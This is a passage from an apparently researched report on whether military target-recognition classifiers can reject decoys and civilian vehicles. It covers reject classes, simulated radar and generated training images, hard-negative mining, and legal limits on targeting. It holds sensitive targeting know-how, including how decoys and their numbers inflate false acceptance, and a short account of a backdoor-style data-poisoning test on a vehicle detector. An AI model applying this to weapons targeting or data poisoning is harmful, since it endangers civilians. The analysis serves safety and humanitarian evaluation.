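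Fang and colleagues also found an exact condition for success when the set of possible target distributions is fixed and inputs stay within a bounded space. A single classifier must be able to come close to the lowest possible error both on the targets and on every kind of non-target that might appear. A realistic decoy makes this condition harder to meet, because the rule that best rejects the decoy may also reject real tanks.

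They also prove that a sufficiently large network can learn the task if targets and non-targets never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy the second condition, but a chip of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 grey levels has about 10^9,864 possible versions. A rule that accepts only the exact images seen in training would eventually succeed, but this is memorisation and would need an impractically large number of examples.

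These theorems assume that training includes no negatives, so they don't rule out a reject class. They still apply to a new type of decoy, except to the extent that it shares features with negatives already in the training set. A decoy builder also controls the gap in the table and tries to make it as small as possible.

### The negatives matter more than the form of the output

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a reject class, outlier exposure and a separate "target or not" classifier would each compute with unlimited data and perfect training. All of them depend on the same quantity, the probability q that an image x is a target rather than one of the training negatives:

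q = p(x | target) × P(target) / [p(x | target) × P(target) + p(x | negative) × P(negative)]

Some of the methods combine q with m, the probability of the most likely target class assuming the image shows a target. K is the number of target classes.

| Method | Score used to accept an image |
|---|---|
| Separate target-or-not classifier | q |
| Reject class, using 1 minus the reject probability | q |
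| Reject class, using the top target probability | q × m |
| Outlier exposure, using the top probability | q × m + (1 − q) / K |

The scores can rank images differently. Suppose one chip has q = 0.7 but could be a tank or a howitzer, so m is 0.6. Another has q = 0.6 but is clearly a tank if it is a target at all, so m is 0.9. The first chip scores higher on q alone, but the second scores higher on q × m (0.54 to 0.42) and with outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend q × m when developers don't know what to expect, because it depends less on the chosen negatives.

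In practice, the reject class, outlier exposure and a target-or-not output that shared a network with the main classifier performed about equally well. With thresholds set to accept 95 percent of known images, each accepted 19 to 20 percent of unfamiliar ones, averaged over several pairs of datasets, while an ordinary classifier accepted 61 percent. All these methods used comparable training. Bisgin and colleagues saw larger differences between a reject class and the entropic loss, but they also weighted the negatives very differently in the two methods.

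The methods all share the term p(x | negative), which depends entirely on which negatives the developers choose. Suppose targets and negatives are equally common, and an image of an inflatable tank has a density of 0.001 among the targets. If the negatives are trees and buses, the image's density among the negatives might be 0.00001, and q is 0.99. If they include similar inflatables, it might be 0.002, and q falls to 0.33. Even a perfectly trained network would accept the decoy if its negatives included no similar inflatables, whichever output it uses.

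If an image resembles neither the targets nor the negatives, both densities are zero and the formula is undefined. The network still produces a score, which depends on how it extrapolates beyond the training data, so this is the open space problem again. Filling the space with negatives would define q everywhere, but random noise can do that without teaching the network anything about decoys.

### Alternatives to a single class

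Several reject classes could surround the targets in the two-feature example, but this takes at least three reject outputs, and a network with 128 unrestricted features would need at least 129. Training them would also require negatives on every side of the targets. Zhao and colleagues split the unknown class into subclasses in a later processing step, so a simple model doesn't have to describe all unknowns as one group. However, splitting doesn't change the ideal answer in Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, because the probabilities of the reject classes still add up to 1 − q, so at most it makes the boundary easier to learn.

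Developers can instead draw a closed boundary around each target class. Garov and Chaudhuri's method does this by accepting an input only if it lies within a distance τ of some training image of a target. If the gap between targets and non-targets is larger than τ, the method never accepts a non-target. But the training images must cover all the ways a real tank can look, or the method will reject some real tanks. If tank images vary in ten independent ways, halving τ multiplies the number of training images needed by about 2^10, or 1,000. When decoys look more like tanks, developers have to use a smaller τ and therefore need more pictures of real tanks.

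Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax, which measures distance from each class's average, also has bounded open space risk. But the bound doesn't help when known and unknown objects overlap in feature space. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that a distance-based check had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

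A third approach is to require positive evidence for the claimed class, so that an image doesn't count as a tank merely because the other classes fit worse. EGUR-A, the 2026 method tested on birds and aircraft, does this by comparing an image with training examples of the predicted class. Zhao and colleagues point out that such methods can fail when an unknown object resembles a known class, because the shared features look like enough evidence. The outline of a turret is therefore weak evidence of a real tank, since a decoy can have one too. The check is more useful if it requires a feature that the sensor can measure and a decoy builder finds hard to copy.

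The software can also pass doubtful chips to a person, which is sensible at an analyst's workstation but impossible on a munition with no link to an operator. But a person can correct only the mistakes that the software flags. Boult, in *Learning and the Unknown*, warned that "uncertain is not unknown", and that a classifier can be confident about unknown objects. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of known images. Methods based on the models' class scores also accepted more than 60 percent of the unknown images on average, and a reviewer would never have seen those. Known images that contained several objects tended to produce high uncertainty. A reviewer might therefore spend much of the day on pictures of a tank parked beside a truck, while the software accepts decoys that it has confidently misclassified. An enemy could also lengthen the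 queue by putting out many cheap decoys that look doubtful.

### Is it enough to cover one theatre?

A military classifier only has to reject the non-targets that its detector passes on in the area where it operates. Wise and colleagues could sort their 1,160 target-like chips into just six types. Scheirer and colleagues accept that training on a very large sample of negatives is appropriate when developers can sample the negative classes well. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, q is already the optimal score if the non-targets encountered in use follow the same distribution as those in training.

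This is a good reply for clutter and civilian traffic. Trees and buses don't change how they look because a classifier has learned to reject them. The mix may shift after a harvest or when a new model of truck arrives, but developers can collect new chips and retrain. They also have a reason to concentrate on one theatre instead of adding every available picture. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a small classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent on known objects whose appearance had changed, for example through noise or a different style. If the same happened with vehicles, a broad set of negatives could make the classifier worse at recognising a real tank covered in snow.

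The reply is much weaker against an enemy who chooses the inputs. The detector removes empty fields, but it won't remove a good decoy, which is built to be detected. The enemy also controls how many decoys appear. Suppose a classifier accepts 1 percent of ordinary non-targets and 80 percent of a new decoy. If the enemy raises the decoy's share of the non-targets that reach the classifier from 2 percent to 20 percent, the overall false acceptance rate rises from 2.6 percent to 16.8 percent, although neither the classifier nor the decoy has changed.

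Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that rejection may work in practice partly because researchers test it on "average-case" samples. They prove that a classifier can learn the task without a fixed gap between targets and non-targets if the density of non-targets changes smoothly enough, so that few of them lie very close to the targets. That assumption may be reasonable for trucks and sheds, but a factory can mass-produce the decoys that most resemble a real tank.

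The problem is easier when the enemy's choices are limited. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained a classifier of ten everyday classes to have low confidence both on outliers and on every slightly altered version of them. A classifier trained with ordinary outlier exposure had low confidence on a picture of a chimpanzee, but became overconfident when an attacker changed each pixel by at most 1 percent of the brightness range. For the same picture and the same limit, the new method guaranteed that confidence in any class would not exceed 22.7 percent. With ten classes, 10 percent would mean complete uncertainty. The guarantee applies to small changes in pixels, and a builder who repaints a decoy or replaces its fabric turret can easily change the image by more than that.

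## Can simulated or generated decoys and confusers replace real ones?

Artificial images can replace many of the real ones used to train a classifier to identify vehicles, but there is much less evidence that they can train it to reject decoys. Rejection depends heavily on which negatives developers use in training, and they usually have fewer images of decoys than of any other negatives.

### Why real examples are scarce

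A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the radar's settings, the ground under the vehicle and the position of its turret. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) argue that training data should cover these variations for every target and for "potential confusing objects", and that measuring them all is impossible in practice. Imaging ten vehicles at three radar angles and every half degree of rotation takes 21,600 images, without including different turret positions or removed fuel tanks.

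Thermal images are scarce too. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes the DSIAC collection, which dates from 2006 and covers nine vehicles. Each video has 1,800 frames of a target moving in a rough circle, so the collection has many images but little variety in its scenes. Ordinary photographs are easier to find, but for *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues could get pictures under camouflage for only seven of the 15 types of military vehicle they wanted.

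Decoys are harder still, because developers rarely have access to an enemy's decoys before they appear in the field. A search of research preprints found no public dataset of simulated decoys either, but the search was too narrow to rule one out.

### Radar images from 3D models

A common way to simulate radar is the "shooting and bouncing rays" method. The developer starts with a 3D model made of small flat facets and gives each facet a material, such as metal or rubber. The software fires a dense grid of rays from the radar's direction and follows each one as it bounces between the hull, the turret and the ground. At the last surface it calculates how much of the wave returns to the radar. It then adds up the returns at each position in the image and applies the blur and noise of the real sensor.

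According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, the Salsa simulator produces all 21,600 images in the synthetic dataset in about seven minutes on one graphics card. The 3D models came from the internet, and nobody adjusted them to match the test vehicles.

The choice of simulator affects accuracy. Camus, Houssay and colleagues gave the same 3D models to Salsa and to MOCEM, an older program that searches a model for the plates and corners that dominate a radar image and calculates their echoes with formulas. Classifiers trained on MOCEM images correctly identified 80.6 percent of real MSTAR vehicles, compared with 86.4 percent for those trained on Salsa images. Training on both gave 87.9 percent.

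The ground also matters, because some of the echo bounces between it and the vehicle. When the Salsa team left out these bounces, accuracy was 78 percent. Perfectly flat ground gave 79 percent, and rough ground gave 82 to 86 percent, depending on the surface.

The combined classifier recognised 99 percent of the real images of the D7 bulldozer without training on any real radar images. Simulated images would probably have been enough to reject the D7 if the developers had labelled it "not a target", which is good evidence that they can replace real images of a known confuser. But the same classifier misclassified 20 percent of real T-72 tanks as T-62s. A good decoy may resemble its original more closely than these two tanks resemble each other, so errors in the simulation could hide the differences needed to tell the decoy from the original.

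A simulator may also leave out physics needed to model some decoys. *SynSAR* (2026) describes a whole-scene simulator whose rays can't pass through solid materials. This limit matters little for a steel hull, but radar waves can pass through thin fabric, so a simulated inflatable tank would lack the echoes from anything inside it.

### Rejecting confusers after simulated training

To test rejection, Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, a small standard type of image classifier, on simulated images of ten target types and three known confusers. The Objectosphere loss was used to shorten the confusers' feature vectors. They then tested the networks on measured radar images, including images of confusers held out of training. They repeated the experiment with up to 250 measured images added to the training set, or about 19 for each of the thirteen types. For each number of added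 images, they trained 25 networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs.

| Training data | Networks | AUROC | Targets named correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 0.82 | 43% | 41% |
| Simulated only | 25 | 0.80 | 35% | 32% |
| With 250 measured images | 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 71% |
| With 250 measured images | 25 | 0.95 | 92% | 74% |

The third column measures how well feature length separates targets from confusers. The fourth column excludes the confusers, and the last treats them as an eleventh class.

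With simulated data alone, averaging 25 networks made every score worse. Flynn and colleagues attribute this to further randomness in the outputs, but averaging normally reduces random errors, so it's more likely that the networks shared the same errors. All 25 learned from the same simulator, so a turret that reflects too strongly in the simulation would cause the same errors in all of them.

The best of these classifiers got only 74 percent of all images right, because many confusers passed the threshold and were classified as one of two target types. Flynn and colleagues then replaced the plain average of the 25 outputs with a small network that learned to combine them. Overall accuracy rose to 76 percent, while the AUROC stayed at 0.95.

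Flynn and colleagues' test set, as they define it, includes new images of the three known confusers as well as the held-out types, and their summary doesn't report results for the two groups separately. The 250 measured images include both targets and known confusers, so the gain could come from either. A developer who faces a new decoy may have plenty of real tank images but only a 3D model of the decoy, and this experiment didn't test that combination.

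The simulated images were also unusually good. Flynn and colleagues used an extended version of SAMPLE, whose makers matched their 3D models to the real vehicles. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that the makers also shifted each measured image to align it with its simulated counterpart, which is impossible in the field because it requires knowing what the vehicle is. When Camus and colleagues undid the shifts and added other versions of two vehicles, the best accuracy among ten training methods fell from 91 to 49 percent.

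However, better training can greatly improve results from simulated images. In the same study, a plain network trained on MOCEM images named 24 percent of real vehicles correctly. The figure rose to 75 percent after the team randomly varied the background, noise, resolution and position of the vehicle during training, added small adversarial changes, and used a larger network and averaging. Flynn and colleagues' 43 percent may therefore reflect their training method as much as their simulator. But none of the three Camus studies of vehicle naming tested rejection of unfamiliar types, so it's unclear whether these changes would help with confusers.

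### Rendered, generated and edited photographs

Developers can simulate ordinary camera images by rendering a 3D model with the software used for animated films. Rendering a thermal image also requires a temperature for every surface, which is hard to guess for a decoy with a heater inside.

Image generators need no 3D model. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, collected 959 photographs of 15 military vehicle types from the web. They used FLUX.1, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a random starting image step by step. FLUX.1 could not draw each type reliably because its training data included too few military vehicles. They trained a small add-on for each type, using 8 or 24 real photographs with captions, and generated 150 new pictures per type.

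They then trained a detector on different mixtures and tested it on 449 real photographs. Scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds each vehicle, identifies it and places a box around it.

| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
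| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered from 3D models | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Rendered images alone scored 26.6, but they were more useful than generated ones as a supplement to real photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest this is because rendering gives better control over shape and viewpoint. FLUX.1 often produced a front view of the vehicle regardless of the viewpoint in its instructions. When they guided it with outlines taken from the 3D models, the score for real and generated images combined rose from 70.9 to 76.0 with 8 photographs, but this method requires a 3D model, as rendering does.

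Fokkinga and colleagues included only real types of military vehicle and generated no decoys or confusers, so their results show only that artificial pictures can improve recognition of targets. A developer could try the same method with eight photographs of a new decoy. The generator could then place the decoy in snow or at the edge of a forest, but if every photograph showed the front, it would have to make up the back. A classifier might learn to reject objects by those made-up details and miss the decoy's real ones.

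Stein and colleagues instead used two image-editing models to add branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage (covers designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor) to 360 existing photographs of uncovered vehicles. A detector trained only on uncovered vehicles scored 86.6 mAP on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. (This version of mAP requires more accurate box positions, so the scores aren't comparable with Fokkinga and colleagues'.) Training with pictures edited by the better model, Qwen, raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9.

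Much of this gain didn't depend on realism. When Stein and colleagues drew black bars across the photographs, the score rose to 62.6, a gain 44 percent as large as Qwen's. The other editing model, Flux.2, did slightly worse than the bars, at 61.4.

Qwen was also much better at common materials than at specialised ones. Its edits raised the score for branches by 20 points but lowered the score for multi-spectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9, probably because its training data contains few such covers. After further training on 14 pairs of images, it produced edits that raised the score to as much as 79.8. An editor may likewise need a few real examples before it can produce useful images of realistic military decoys.

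These edits produced camouflaged targets, not decoys. They could still help a decoy classifier avoid rejecting real targets with unfamiliar outlines, such as a tank under netting. Editing a tank into a decoy, for instance by adding seams or a sagging gun barrel, would be a different experiment. Stein and colleagues had to remove pictures in which the editor had enlarged or deleted the barrel by mistake, so a developer would also have to check that the edited decoys had only the intended faults.

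### Making outliers from the targets themselves

Developers who have no model or photograph of a decoy can still make negatives from their target images. They can blend targets with other images or make adversarial changes to outliers, and both methods have helped somewhat with unfamiliar types. A more recent method uses an image generator to turn a target into something similar but different.

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, do this in four steps:

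1. The software takes the name of a target class, such as "screw", and finds related words, such as "nail". It also adds descriptions of faults, such as "broken screw", and discards words too close to the original.
2. It adds noise to a real image of the target, stopping well before the image disappears.
3. A diffusion model removes the noise while a second model, which scores how well pictures match words, steers the result towards the new description.
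4. The software discards results that still match the original name too well, and trains the classifier with the rest as an extra reject class.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared this with other sources of outliers on six datasets. In each test, one class played the part of the target. The table gives AUROC values for unaltered test images:

| Source of outliers | Small everyday photos | Head CT scans | Faults in manufactured goods | Average of all six datasets |
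|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet blended with targets | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| RODEO | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

RODEO had almost no advantage on everyday photographs, where real photographs already make reasonable outliers, but it helped a great deal with CT scans, which look nothing like ImageNet images. That is encouraging for radar, where suitable outliers are also hard to find. When an attacker altered the pixels, RODEO averaged 0.66, compared with 0.37 for ImageNet outliers.

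The result for manufactured goods is less encouraging, and it's probably the closest to the decoy problem. RODEO scored 0.62, while PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with patches from defect-free products and uses no artificial outliers, scored 0.996. Part of the gap comes from RODEO's training against pixel attacks, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. PatchCore isn't trained this way, and it scored only 0.065 under attack.

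Blending did badly in this comparison, although Zhang and colleagues had found that it helped with unfamiliar aircraft and cars. Different labels may explain the different results. Zhang and colleagues labeled a half-and-half blend as partly a target, while a plain reject label trains the network to treat the same blend as entirely non-target.

Mirzaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for using varied outliers. Suppose all targets lie close to one point in feature space and all non-targets lie at a distance α from it. If the training outliers lie in only one direction, the best boundary is a flat one halfway between them and the targets. The classifier then accepts every non-target on the opposite side as a target, so the error is 50 percent when half the inputs are such non-targets. If the outliers surround the targets, the best boundary is a sphere of radius α/2, and the error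 falls to zero. The calculation assumes that every non-target stays at distance α, but a good decoy would lie closer to the targets.

Generating outliers closer to the targets risks producing actual targets. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that generators often produce recognisable members of the known classes, such as a horse among images meant to contain no horses. Detection got worse as the share of these mistakes rose. In a military classifier, the same mistake would mean training on pictures of tanks labelled "not a target", which encourages the classifier to reject real targets. RODEO's descriptions of faults could cause this too, because a damaged tank may still work.

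As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues divide the generator's input space into two separate regions and treat images from one as stand-ins for targets and images from the other as stand-ins for non-targets. This doesn't require every generated image to be a true outlier. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, and another part of the training makes its features for the target stand-ins match those of real targets. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known images, the share of outliers accepted on three photograph collections was 12 to 21 percentage points lower than with an earlier method that also used generated outliers.

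### When the simulator gives the answer away

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 5,000 real images of tanks and 5,000 simulated images of decoys, and the simulated noise is slightly too smooth. The classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by the noise alone. It will also score perfectly on a test with new simulated decoys. But a real decoy has real noise, so the classifier will accept it as a tank.

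Some generated-outlier methods have this arrangement. In *Threshold-Free Adaptive Open-Set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition*, Li, Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on real radar images of seven MSTAR vehicles and filled its reject class with generated images. They also trained the same network to score how real each image looked. The classifier reached 91.7 percent accuracy in a test that also included real images of three unfamiliar vehicles.

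The network can't have relied entirely on signs that an image was generated. If it had, it would have accepted all 587 images of the unfamiliar vehicles, and its accuracy on the full test set couldn't have exceeded 76 percent. Its accuracy was 91.7 percent, so it must have rejected roughly two thirds of them or more. Real negatives are valuable in testing because a test on more generated images couldn't have ruled out that the network relied entirely on those signs.

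In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) trained two detectors on real radar backgrounds with simulated military vehicles pasted in. Since every target was a pasted simulation, the detectors could have learned to find traces of pasting or simulation instead of vehicles, a related problem that the researchers checked for.

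The team therefore simulated a house and a tree, pasted them into real backgrounds in the same way, and ran both detectors on the images. The detectors' average precision on these objects was only 9.8 and 7.9 percent, where lower is better. On real vehicles cut out of MSTAR images and pasted into the backgrounds, it was 89 and 91 percent. The team also joined whole MSTAR chips into larger images, so that every vehicle kept its original surroundings. The detectors scored 98 and 85 percent on these, so they didn't need pasting marks around a vehicle to find it.

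This is good evidence that the detectors weren't simply detecting any pasted object. It is weaker evidence about how often they reported a house as a target, because the few detections fell on bright points of the houses, and a small box around a bright corner may overlap too little with the whole house to count. Houses and trees are also easy to reject. A detector that responded to any pasted object with strong metallic echoes would not report the tree and would seldom report the house, but it would still report a simulated bulldozer as a target.

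For a decoy classifier, the most useful check is the reverse, which is to show it a simulated version of the real tank, made with the same software as the decoy. If the classifier rejects the simulated tank but accepts real ones, it has probably learned to recognise the simulator's output. A better precaution is to include simulated and real images of both groups in training, as Flynn and colleagues did, so that the classifier can infer little about an image's label from its origin. The origin is still a strong clue if the proportions differ greatly, for example if 90 percent of the tank images are real but only 5 percent of the decoy images are. Developers who have no real decoy images can at least train on simulated tanks alongside simulated decoys, and leave real tanks out or give them little weight.

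Camus, Houssay and colleagues conclude that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and checking the finished classifier than for training it. However, Flynn and colleagues' large gain from 250 measured images suggests that real measurements can be valuable in training too. The right choice probably depends on how many real images there are. A developer with only 30 pictures of a decoy should keep them for the test, because only real images can show whether the classifier rejects the actual object. If there are several hundred from different days and places, some can go into training.

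## Does training on civilian look-alikes protect civilian vehicles?

Training on civilian look-alikes can protect vehicles that look at least slightly different from military ones, but it can't protect a pickup that looks exactly like the ones soldiers are driving. It should work better than training on decoys, because pictures of civilian vehicles are easy to get and manufacturers don't redesign those vehicles to fool classifiers.

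### Training on the classifier's own mistakes

A drone over a city can film far more civilian vehicles than a developer could usefully train on. Hard-negative mining is a way of choosing among them. *Representation Learning from Limited Educational Data with Crowdsourced Labels* (2020) notes that researchers originally called it bootstrapping and had already studied it for at least 20 years. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) describes the procedure for faces. For vehicles, the steps would be:

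1. Train a first model on targets and a random sample of non-targets.
2. Run it on civilian scenes and collect the objects that it most confidently reports as targets.
3. Add these mistakes to the training set as non-targets and train again.
4. Repeat several times, until the results are good enough.

The face detector's training batches had three background regions for every face, so that the added mistakes didn't leave too few faces in each batch.

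Random civilian images teach a classifier little because it already gets most of them right. If the classifier gives a white hatchback a reject probability of 0.999, training pushes the reject score up with a strength of only 0.001. If it gives a green lorry a reject probability of only 0.1, the push is 0.9, as much as from 900 such hatchbacks. *Learning detectors quickly using structured covariance matrices* (2014) makes a similar point about an older type of linear classifier, whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. Random civilian images are useful mainly for training the first model.

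*Fine-Grained Hard Negative Mining* (2023) tested this on microscope images in which the targets were dividing cells. It ranked the negatives by the first model's confidence and kept those above a cutoff. The best cutoff kept 121,738 negatives and gave better validation results than choosing negatives at random, but finding it required searching.

Mining also picks out labelling errors, because an unlabelled army truck in a "civilian" scene will look like one of the classifier's most confident mistakes, so someone has to check the mined images before each new round.

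Training on very close look-alikes can lower recognition of real targets even when every label is right. Suppose the training set has 100 images of military trucks and 100 of civilian trucks that look the same at the drone's resolution. Even the best classifier can only give each truck a 50 percent probability of being military. If mining adds 300 more of these civilian images, that probability falls to 20 percent. With a threshold of 40 percent, the software goes from accepting all of these trucks to rejecting all of them, including the military ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

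Inkawhich measured a small loss of this kind on the ten MSTAR vehicles. With 25 labelled images per type, outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 90.6 to 89.3 percent, but with only five it raised accuracy slightly. Most of the outliers were ships, so closer look-alikes could lower accuracy more. Developers can limit the loss by checking after each round how many real targets the model still finds.

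### Why a low error rate can still mean mostly false alerts

Suppose a classifier sees 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are targets, and finds 95 percent of the targets. The share of its alerts that are real is

real alerts / all alerts = (0.95 × 20) / (0.95 × 20 + a × 9,980)

where a is the false acceptance rate:

| False acceptance rate | Targets reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Alerts that are real |
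|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 1 | 95% |

At a false acceptance rate of 1 percent, the classifier correctly rejects 99 percent of civilian vehicles, yet five out of six alerts are false because civilian vehicles are so much more common than targets. Hard-negative training is therefore very useful if it cuts this rate to 0.1 percent, even if the classifier misses somewhat more targets. If the share of targets found fell to 85 percent, the classifier would miss three targets instead of one, but 63 percent of its alerts would still be real. The gain also depends on how rare targets are. With only two targets among the 10,000 vehicles, a false acceptance rate of 0.1 percent again means that only 16 percent of alerts are real.

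An average false-alert rate also doesn't show which drivers are most at risk. Suppose a classifier raises ten false alerts among 10,000 civilian vehicles, a rate of 0.1 percent, and all ten come from a group of 200 green lorries. It then mistakes 5 percent of these lorries for targets, and their drivers face 50 times the average risk. Testers should report the rate for each type of civilian vehicle, especially those that resemble targets.

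Testers need to test about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a single false acceptance to be 95 percent confident that the false acceptance rate is below 0.1 percent. The calculation is the same as for held-out decoy types.

### What the public data contain

Cuellar and colleagues used the US Army's infrared collection with 11 classes, of which only the pickup and the SUV are civilian. Their AUROC of 0.90 for unknown vehicles pools these two with a tank and an anti-aircraft gun, so it doesn't show how well the method rejects civilian vehicles.

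*ATRNet-STAR* lists two older radar datasets of civilian vehicles. CV Domes, from 2010, has simulated signatures of 10 vehicles, and Gotcha, from 2012, has measured data on 13 types. Both come as raw echoes, so researchers can't use them as easily as MSTAR's ready-made images.

ATRNet-STAR itself is much larger. Its 40 vehicle types are 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. The stated total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya reports 97,375 distinct images in the public release.

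None of the 40 types is military, so a developer would have to take the tanks from another collection, probably MSTAR. But MSTAR's images have a resolution of 0.3 metres and mostly show grass at one American site, while ATRNet-STAR's have a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 metres and show five kinds of scene in China. A classifier trained on both could tell tanks from cars by image sharpness or background alone. It might then mistake a car for a tank when the car is on grass and the radar has a coarser resolution.

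Few public photograph collections have both military and civilian classes. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, built one, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Two standard detectors trained on it had F1 scores of 94 and 95 percent. F1 combines the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of real objects found. However, the objects are unrealistically large in the pictures. There is also no class for civilian trucks, so a detector could do well by labelling every truck military. The collection is too small to establish a false acceptance rate below 0.1 percent.

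The same study shows how much wrong labels can degrade a detector. To imitate an enemy tampering with the data, the team added a small printed pattern to some training images and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. When the team altered 30 percent of the images, the newer detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 95 percent to between 80 and 86 percent. The detector also classified many images without the pattern as military trucks.

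Other military datasets have no separate class for civilian vehicles. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) used KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with seven classes. One class is simply "vehicle", and none is specifically civilian. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) gathered 18,421 frames from social media and sorted the vehicles into heavily armoured vehicles, lighter military vehicles and trucks. The second class includes "militarized cars", but there is no class for ordinary cars.

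STORE, a new European military test set, includes both military and civilian vehicles. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) merged them into one class so that they could test detectors trained on civilian data, which meant a detector got full credit for finding a vehicle whether it was a tank or a van. They also used VisDrone, a public collection of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. It has 2.5 million labels and could supply civilian scenes for hard-negative mining.

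### How often do classifiers confuse civilian and military vehicles?

Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction directly in *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis*. They added 1,860 images of military vehicles to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs that includes civilian trucks. Their neural network, which uses a formula from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer, averaged about 92 percent accuracy late in training and peaked at 99 percent.

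These figures come from the training data, so accuracy on new pictures could be lower. The military pictures also came from different sources than the civilian ones, which may have made the two groups easier to separate. Even if the network kept 92 percent accuracy on both groups in the field, it would label about 800 civilian vehicles as military in the example of 10,000, and only 2 percent of its alerts would be correct.

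The network misclassified some civilian trucks and fire engines as military. Maksimovic and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate red with military vehicles, because some training pictures showed artillery or tanks firing with a red flame. They support this only with examples, but developers could test it by adding fire engines to the training set as hard negatives and checking whether the mistakes stop.

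A follow-up, *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026), examines more examples from a dataset that it describes as too small for firm conclusions. The quantum-inspired network tended to misclassify trucks that had dark cabs or trailers carrying long green loads that could pass for missiles. An ordinary network also misclassified obviously civilian trucks with white cabs. The paper treats the first kind of mistake as more reasonable because a person might make it too. But a human reviewer is therefore less likely to correct it, which makes it worse for the driver in one respect.

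Poor video adds to the problem. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general image-and-text model, without extra training, on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. The model had to name each vehicle's function, such as armoured carrier or military truck. Its accuracy was 81 percent on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third, depending on footage quality. This suggests that a false acceptance rate measured on clear video may not hold on blurred video, although it wasn't a test of civilian vehicles.

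### When the answer isn't in the picture

Software can already recognise civilian vehicle types quite well. In a test reported by *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026), a roadside system that could answer "unknown" correctly identified 200 of 217 pickups. Of the other 17, it labelled 12 as SUVs and two as passenger cars, and answered "unknown" for three. But an army can't determine whether it may attack a vehicle just by identifying it as a pickup.

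In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes objects that are military objectives by nature, such as warships and military radars, from civilian objects that become military objectives through their use or intended purpose. It says that recognising the second kind depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that don't suit a general target profile. Under ICRC guidance on military AI, such an object is a military objective only if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A lorry might meet this test while it is carrying shells and no longer meet it later that day, when it is carrying bread.

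Suppose 3 of 100 identical pickups on a road are carrying soldiers' ammunition under a cover. Even the best classifier can only give each pickup a 3 percent probability of being military, so it must accept all 100 or reject them all. A million more training pictures would make the 3 percent estimate more precise but would not help the classifier distinguish the pickups.

Even that figure may not hold on another road. If the training pictures come mostly from combat footage, perhaps 80 percent of the pickups in them are military, and the classifier will tend to give any pickup a high score. If the developers use pickups only as civilian negatives, the classifier may reject one with a machine gun in the back. Developers can train the classifier on mounted guns, which are visible, but not on the hidden cargo. According to the 2026 follow-up, civilian vehicles repurposed for combat are "unlikely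 to be reliably addressed by any near-term technology".

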